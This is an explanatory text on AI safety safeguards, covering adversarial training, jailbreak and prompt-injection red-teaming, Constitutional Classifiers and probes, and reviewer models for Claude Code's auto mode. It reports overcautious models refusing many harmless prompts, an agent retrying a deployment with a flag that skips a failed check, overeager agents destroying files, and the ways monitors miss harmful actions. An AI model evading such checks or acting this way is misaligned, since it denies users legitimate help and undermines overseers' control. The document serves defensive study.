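Text has no obvious equivalent of changing every number by at most 0.03, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore often use a different goal for language models, which *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes as avoiding harmful content regardless of which prompt might draw it out. People or other models search for prompts that make the model fail, and developers train it to respond safely to them. Some methods also make small changes to the numbers that represent a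 prompt inside the model, where the original formula still applies.

Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways this training can fall short. The search may miss the worst change to a given prompt, or the training prompts may cover too little of the language people use. They argue that earlier methods dealt with the first problem and neglected the second. That neglect would explain why a model can resist an elaborate machine-made attack and still comply with the same request in different, ordinary wording.

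Their remedy is to have another model generate many natural prompts that could lead to a harmful answer, then train on 1,600 of them with small changes added. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods on two open models. They also prove that the average loss on the generated prompts differs from the true average by at most 2 × M × d, where M is the largest possible loss and d measures how far the generated prompts are from the real distribution. If M is 1 and d is 0.1, the true average could be up to 0.2 higher than the average on the generated prompts. But nobody can calculate d for real prompts, because that would require the full distribution of prompts that lead to harm, which nobody has.

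A hardened model can also look safer than it is if developers test it with old attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind hardened Gemini 2.5 against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Attacks that the researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% on Gemini 2.5.

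The researchers then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best one succeeded 53.6% of the time in a test with an email tool, which the training had covered, and 94.6% of the time with a calendar tool, which it had not, so the 18% figure alone would have been very misleading. The training still made new attacks succeed less often than they had on Gemini 2.0, by 47 percentage points averaged over three attack methods and both tools.

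Adding a written warning to the model's prompt cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had limited the success rate of this type of attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that test seems to have come from the warning. The researchers used the same attack programs for training and testing. They describe protection against unknown attacks as "unquantifiable" and adversarial training as necessary but not sufficient.

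### Attackers that learn

Developers can train the attacker alongside the defender so that the attacks adapt as the defender improves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both roles while a separate reward model judged the results. They proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely.

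The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero, so the defender can always avoid a negative score by refusing. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could gain by using that prompt every time, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the reward model, which counts an answer as safe whenever it fails to detect the harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. In their experiments on five models, the training cut attack success by up to 95%.

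An attacker trained against a fixed defender tends to repeat itself. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that kept changing, its attacks were 17.8% more varied. But training both sides doesn't always prevent repetition. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that joint training with GRPO tended to reduce the variety of attacks, which may leave the defender vulnerable to kinds of attack it has not seen.

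A defender can also resist attacks by refusing harmless requests too. The hardened model in *CHASE* (2026) complied with only 44.4% of 250 harmless test prompts and refused more than 70% of those with figurative language. Some of the harmless prompts it refused resembled attacks from its training. Liu and colleagues discourage over-refusal by rewarding the attacker whenever the defender refuses a harmless request.

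OpenAI has used a trained attacker on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against many defenders at once, because an attacker with only one opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which it released, while keeping GPT-Red internal.

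Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held entire datasets and all agentic coding out of training. The share of attacks the model resisted in these held-out tests rose above 50% and reached 89% in the best case. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

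That exercise is a better test than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would do. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of an attacker were nearly always better at breaking every version of the defender. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

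A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. The Decoder puts the rate at about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 18 tries. For direct injections, in which the hostile instructions are in the user's own message, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a failure rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the attacker would need about 1,400 tries for the same chance. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals, but all these measurements come from the model's developer.

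OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training as a continuing process. Whenever an automated attacker finds a new kind of attack on the company's browser agent, developers train an updated agent to resist it. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

### A story filter under attack

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), an early project at Redwood Research, applied adversarial training to an evaluator. A language model added one sentence to each short excerpt from fan fiction. A classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury to a character, and the language model tried again until one passed. An accepted injury stood in for a catastrophe that a real system must never cause.

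The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still passed.
3. Contractors wrote more passages with the help of software that suggested changes.

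The number of training examples stayed the same, so any improvement would come from the kind of examples rather than the number.

Ziegler and colleagues set the final classifier to reject any continuation to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. At this strict threshold, its false-alarm rate was 24.5%, but a false alarm did little harm because the language model could write another sentence. Readers preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

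Of 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the final classifier missed two of these, a miss rate of 0.08%. With so few misses, the true rate could be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence. The classifier had also missed two before any adversarial training, so its low miss rate on ordinary text seems to come mostly from the strict threshold. The test was too small to show whether adversarial training had lowered the rate further.

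The benefit appeared when people tried to make the classifier fail.

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

A contractor could still find a failure in less than an hour. The passages that got past the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. Many of the contractors' later successes were borderline, with an injury only implied. But when the researchers used the software themselves, they found more blatant failures, with direct injuries. The longer search times therefore depended partly on who was searching, and they don't show how many failures were left.

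Ziegler and colleagues think many of the failures came from the classifier's limited ability, since it had only 304 million parameters. They expected larger models to do much better but still misunderstand some things that people don't. They also left open how to measure very low miss rates, because the best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss on their large test set.

### Combining the methods

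| | GAN training | Adversarial training | Safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target of attack** | The discriminator | The model that developers want to harden | The evaluator, if someone tries to get a harmful output past it |
| **What learns** | Both networks | The hardened model, and sometimes the attacker | Usually nothing while it is in use |
| **What developers keep** | The generator | The hardened model | The evaluator, alongside the generator |
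| **When it runs** | During training | During training, and again for updates | Whenever the generator produces an output that needs checking |
| **What success looks like** | The discriminator can only guess | Attacks fail and ordinary performance holds up | Harmful outputs stop and harmless ones pass |
| **What it guarantees** | A match with the data, under ideal conditions | Resistance to every allowed change, if the loss is near zero for all of them | For a learned evaluator, a measured miss rate on similar cases |

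Adversarial training can improve the generator, as with GPT-5.6, or the evaluator, as with the story filter. It can also harden the reward models used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Adv-RM, that trains a generator to write poor answers that a reward model overrates, then trains the reward model on those answers. This targets the blind spots that cause overoptimization, but Adv-RM's developers did not test the retrained reward model against standard attacks.

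A hardened generator still needs a gate, because its training can't stop a harmful output from taking effect if a new attack works.

Adversarial training removes the failures that attackers managed to find, and those that remain may also be harder for the gate to catch, especially if developers hardened both parts using the same attacks. In the earlier example, the generator produced ten harmful outputs in every 10,000, and the gate let one through. Suppose training reduces the ten harmful outputs to one. If the gate still misses one in ten, an average of 0.1 harmful outputs per 10,000 will get through, but if it misses half of the remaining failures, the average is 0.5. Developers therefore need to measure the gate's miss rate again after they harden the generator.

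An evaluator can also affect what the generator learns. Google's researchers used a classifier to remove training examples in which Gemini had followed the planted instructions. Any it missed would have stayed in the data as examples of correct behaviour.

The attacks are useful for both the generator and the evaluator. OpenAI uses what its automated attacker finds to improve its browser agent, its monitoring and other safeguards. But once developers have trained an evaluator on an attack, the evaluator's performance on that attack no longer fairly measures its miss rate, so they need to set some attacks aside before training.

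## Classifiers that screen a language model's text

Adversarial training makes a language model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers, but new attacks keep succeeding, so developers also add separate classifiers. Each classifier is an evaluator that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and stops the exchange if it detects forbidden content.

An evaluator doesn't need special training to be useful. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary language models whether a request, an answer or the two together were safe. They tested 100 harmful requests, each combined with an attack on the generator. Without an evaluator, 45% to 95% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the generator. With a general-purpose model as the evaluator, at most 1% succeeded when it read only the request, and at most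 15% when it read the answer, alone or with the request.

The protection weakened when the attack also targeted the evaluator. In one such test, the attack's success rate rose to 59%, compared with 95% against the unprotected generator. There were no more than two false alarms per 100 plain harmless requests. But by the 3/n rule, even zero false alarms in 100 requests can't rule out a true rate of nearly 3%, which would be far too high for a public chatbot.

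### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of classifiers built for this job. The classifiers are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because someone without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row to make a chemical or biological weapon.

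The developers start with a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and allowed content. In the published example, which covers chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products.

A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers vary these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add ordinary harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the mixture. Including examples from the allowed categories improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without raising more false alarms.

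One classifier reads the request before the model answers, and a second reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. Users don't have to wait for a check of the whole answer, but the system can't take back what it has already shown them. When Sharma and colleagues cut answers off where the classifier would have stopped them, harmful information had already appeared in 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

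A single high estimate is enough to end a harmless answer, so the training has to discourage brief spikes. Towards the end of training, the classifier's score at token t is therefore its highest estimate so far:

score(t) = max over s ≤ t of p(s)

Here p(s) is the estimate after token s. An early spike in a harmless answer therefore counts as an error at every later token too.

### Results with and without the classifiers

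Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thousands of machine-generated jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the exact success rate.

| | Model alone | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in ordinary use | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
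| Compute | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that the model alone would have let through (4.4 divided by 86). The rise in refusals amounted to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. The compute figure is estimated from Anthropic's prices for each model.

Machine-generated attacks don't adapt to the classifiers, so Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find one method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, the best report answered five.

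The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was far too much for a product. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week and invited people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them.

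The grader was a language model, and it made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers in the prototype test were much less useful than their scores indicated. Another apparent universal jailbreak was the result of a software error. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the system could still send up to 128 more tokens before it stopped.

Sharma and colleagues use the results to illustrate how partial protection might add up. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps, and someone with an unguarded model completes each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers, they assume that an attacker gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, and that a partial answer leads to success half the time. The chance of completing a step is then

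0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. But this calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts. An attacker could notice that a step had failed and ask again, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

### Judging the request and the answer together

Further testing showed that reading requests and answers separately can miss harmful exchanges, because either part may look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and then keeps judging the whole exchange as the model writes its answer. They then made two versions that use less compute.

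In their tests, an attack counts as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
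| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between tests.

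Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the version with a probe and found no universal jailbreak. This result, too, depends on who was searching. Outside experts found a universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, although the paid participants found none.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% is relative to the earlier figure of 0.38%, which was an increase over the model's own refusals in a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is only about a third.

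### A cheap first screen

The versions that use less compute are *cascades*, in which a lightweight evaluator screens everything and sends suspicious cases to a stronger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Developers can set a low threshold for the first evaluator because a false alarm there uses some extra compute but doesn't itself cause a refusal. The threshold needs to be low because the second evaluator, like the second stage in Claude Code, can't catch what the first one misses.

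In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, a small language model screened all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. The small model used about 77% of the cascade's compute, so the researchers looked for a screen that needed less.

They replaced it with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that takes the generator's *activations* as input and outputs a probability of harm. Activations are the numbers the generator computes internally as it processes each token. The probe needs very little computation because the generator has already produced them. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

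Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. The harmless paragraph has a low score, so it receives little weight even when the exchange later turns harmful. A high score in a harmless exchange receives a lot of weight. Averaging also keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm.

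For exchanges that the probe passes on, the final score combines both evaluators:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe and a classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and did better than two classifiers together. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Using a different method therefore seems to have reduced the overlap in what the evaluators missed, even though all three learned from similar data. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which could make the combinations look better than they are, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

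Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the classifier and the system flagged about 50 for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### What separation makes possible

Sharma and colleagues turned to separate classifiers partly because training the generator had worked less well. In their early experiments, improvements from adversarial training didn't reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code. With a separate classifier, developers can respond to a new attack by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifier, without changing the generator. The probe lacks part of this advantage because it reads the activations of one particular model, so developers need a new probe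 for each new generator.

Separation also lets developers fit the classifier to a narrow definition of harm. Sharma and colleagues got the best results by starting from a language model without safety training. They say this is because safety training teaches a model its own idea of harm, for example that every discussion of explosives is dangerous, and this conflicts with a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

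Developers can also measure what each classifier contributes. On a sample of prompts from the prototype test, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own safety training. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The rate without classifiers was already low, probably because participants had changed many of the questions so much that they were no longer requests for the same dangerous information.

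### Harms that the text doesn't reveal

A narrow classifier ignores most kinds of harm by design. The examples of allowed content for the chemical-weapons classifier included requests for help with phishing scams and homemade guns. The classifier therefore learned to let those requests through, so the generator's own training or another classifier had to stop them.

A person can also split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. An exchange classifier may recognize the harm if the pieces appear together in one conversation. But if the person asks about each piece in a separate conversation, a classifier that reads one exchange at a time may find nothing forbidden in any of them.

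Disguising a request often makes the answer worse, which gives some protection. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. Because of this difference, they warn that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

Expert content causes the most false alarms. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. In ordinary conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on the test questions, so some of the errors come from the classifiers' limited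 ability.

A larger classifier can't resolve cases where the harm depends on the user's purpose. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question and need the same answer. This is a case of the informed oversight problem. Developers have to infer the user's purpose from other evidence, such as the user's history, or accept that the classifier will block some legitimate requests or allow some harmful ones.

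OpenAI's safeguards use some information from outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. The system card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, describes screening that resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI uses classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and it scans certain conversations to block unsafe outputs in real time.

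OpenAI's and Anthropic's published jailbreak results are not comparable. OpenAI runs the tests in the Astra card without its production classifiers, so they measure the generator's own resistance, while Anthropic's red-teaming measures the generator and classifiers together.

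## Reviewer models that approve an agent's actions

Text classifiers look for forbidden content, but a coding agent's command can do serious harm without containing any. A force-push, for example, overwrites the history of a branch on a shared server. Programmers routinely do this to their own branches, but doing it to a colleague's branch can destroy that person's work. Whether the agent may run the command depends on what the user authorized and what the command would affect.

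Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed and only 3% of its individual actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, and that tools shouldn't treat them as permission for similar actions later.

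In auto mode, a reviewer model makes most of these decisions instead. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch post from March 2026, offered it as a research preview and still recommended running it in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

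### One command through auto mode

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skips the check. In auto mode, the second command would go through several stages.

1. Claude Code compares the command with its permission rules. These allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and whatever the user has chosen to allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is incomplete.
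2. If the action only edits a file inside the project, it goes ahead without review, because the user can inspect and undo the edit through version control. A deployment doesn't qualify.
3. The classifier's first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. It flags the command.
4. The second stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. It checks the command against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. The user wanted a deployment but never said to skip the check, so the classifier blocks the command.
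5. The agent receives the reason for the denial and can try to fix the failed check or ask the user. After repeated denials, Claude Code hands the decision to the user.

The second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first because the two inputs are nearly identical.

The product comes with more than twenty block rules, which users and companies can edit. The default rules cover actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. Another setting lists the systems the classifier should trust. By default, the list includes only the code repository the user is working in.

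The prompt also instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. Another instruction is to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as a request to make changes.

### What the reviewer reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other operations the agent requests), but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. It can often judge a call without the results. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can block the command without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask the agent to send the passwords anywhere.

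Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When the classifier also received the explanations and results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the verdict. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate of the three, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons. With a set of 52 cases, a single case changes the miss rate by almost two percentage points, so small differences between designs would mean little.

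The chosen design loses *provenance*, the record of where information came from. For example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or invented it. It also can't read a script that was already in the project, even if the agent has just opened it, because the contents arrived as a tool result.

Later versions restore some of this context without relying on the agent's account. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the repository's current status. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

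The agent still reads tool results, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take control of the agent. Delegation creates another gap because the agent's assignment to a subordinate agent replaces the user's message, so everything in it would look authorized. Claude Code therefore reviews the assignment before the subordinate starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

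### Misjudged consent

Anthropic names four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. An *overeager* agent is trying to help but does more than the user authorized. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file while working on a harmless task. Anthropic tuned its classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

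In the March tests, the second stage also raised the miss rate on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate on overeager actions runs from about 9% to 30%. Its ends are the rates r that lie exactly 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate:

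|9/52 − r| = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/52)

The interval covers only chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning a force-push. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

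The company has since made some actions off limits to the agent even with the user's consent. The classifier is now supposed to block any attempt to send code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Models can judge consent well when it is clearly written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 scenarios, each with an agent requesting the same operation in four situations, two of them with valid permission. For example, a refund might be allowed under an active delegation but forbidden after that delegation is revoked. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the situations wrong. On the 160 test cases, two of eight reviewers made no mistakes. Of the other six, one approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. It was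 a content-safety classifier that had learned to recognize harmful text, not missing permission.

Jing and colleagues also found that a reviewer can fail often even when few harmful actions occur. When they asked one model for a detailed, structured verdict, it gave no usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The system blocked the operation each time, so these failures looked like careful denials. Forcing the model to follow a fixed output format made every verdict usable.

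### People and the reviewer on the same commands

In August, Anthropic reported a comparison of auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

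Anthropic gives enough counts to reconstruct how the decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so commands that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. This is another case of checks making overlapping errors. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than auto mode alone.

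Fatigue seems to explain some of the difference. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But even the early rate was low. The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own projects. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, while most of the misses examined in March involved a mistake about consent. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side rejected.

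People did much better in a smaller experiment with fewer prompts, and an automatic reviewer did no better than they did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action, a second relied on automatic review by a model, and a third set standing rules in advance. The published results imply that about 40% of the excessive actions went through with individual approval, 46% with automatic review and 60% with standing rules.

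Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did.

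### Why the miss rates differ

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and Apollo tested it again. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

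An independent test produced much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, extent or risk of the task was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The classifier reviewed 160 of these actions and missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authorization. Its false-alarm rate was 31.9%.

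| Harmful cases | Share missed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% | A vendor hired by Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
| Reviewed actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |

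These percentages can't be ranked or read as a trend, because each test used a different kind of harmful action. The planted commands were easy to recognize, Apollo's attacks were meant to get past the classifier, and Ji and colleagues chose requests that make consent hard to judge. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects "a fundamentally different workload" and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The classifier also changed between March and August. None of the tests measures the miss rate for an ordinary user, who would encounter an unknown mixture of these cases.

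Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in every test in the table except the last. Apollo used attacks that Anthropic had never received, which reduces the risk that Anthropic tuned its product to the test. Anthropic still had influence over which tests to commission and publish.

### Actions and effects outside the review

A reviewer can't block an action that never reaches it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Counting these edits raised the overall miss rate to 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, on tasks that involved cleaning up old files and records. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files directly, which had the same effect but didn't trigger a review.

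Version control makes it easy to reverse an edit to source code, but an edit to a file that records the state of a running system may have consequences that restoring the file won't undo.

Other actions do harm that isn't visible in what the reviewer sees. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project lists under that name, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command.

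With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran without an approval step. The researchers used Anthropic's program and rules, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the product as Anthropic sells it.

Wu and colleagues propose running each command before deciding whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's working environment, disconnects it from the network and executes the command. It records what changed, which protected files the command read and whether it tried to contact another computer. A reviewer model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

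| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

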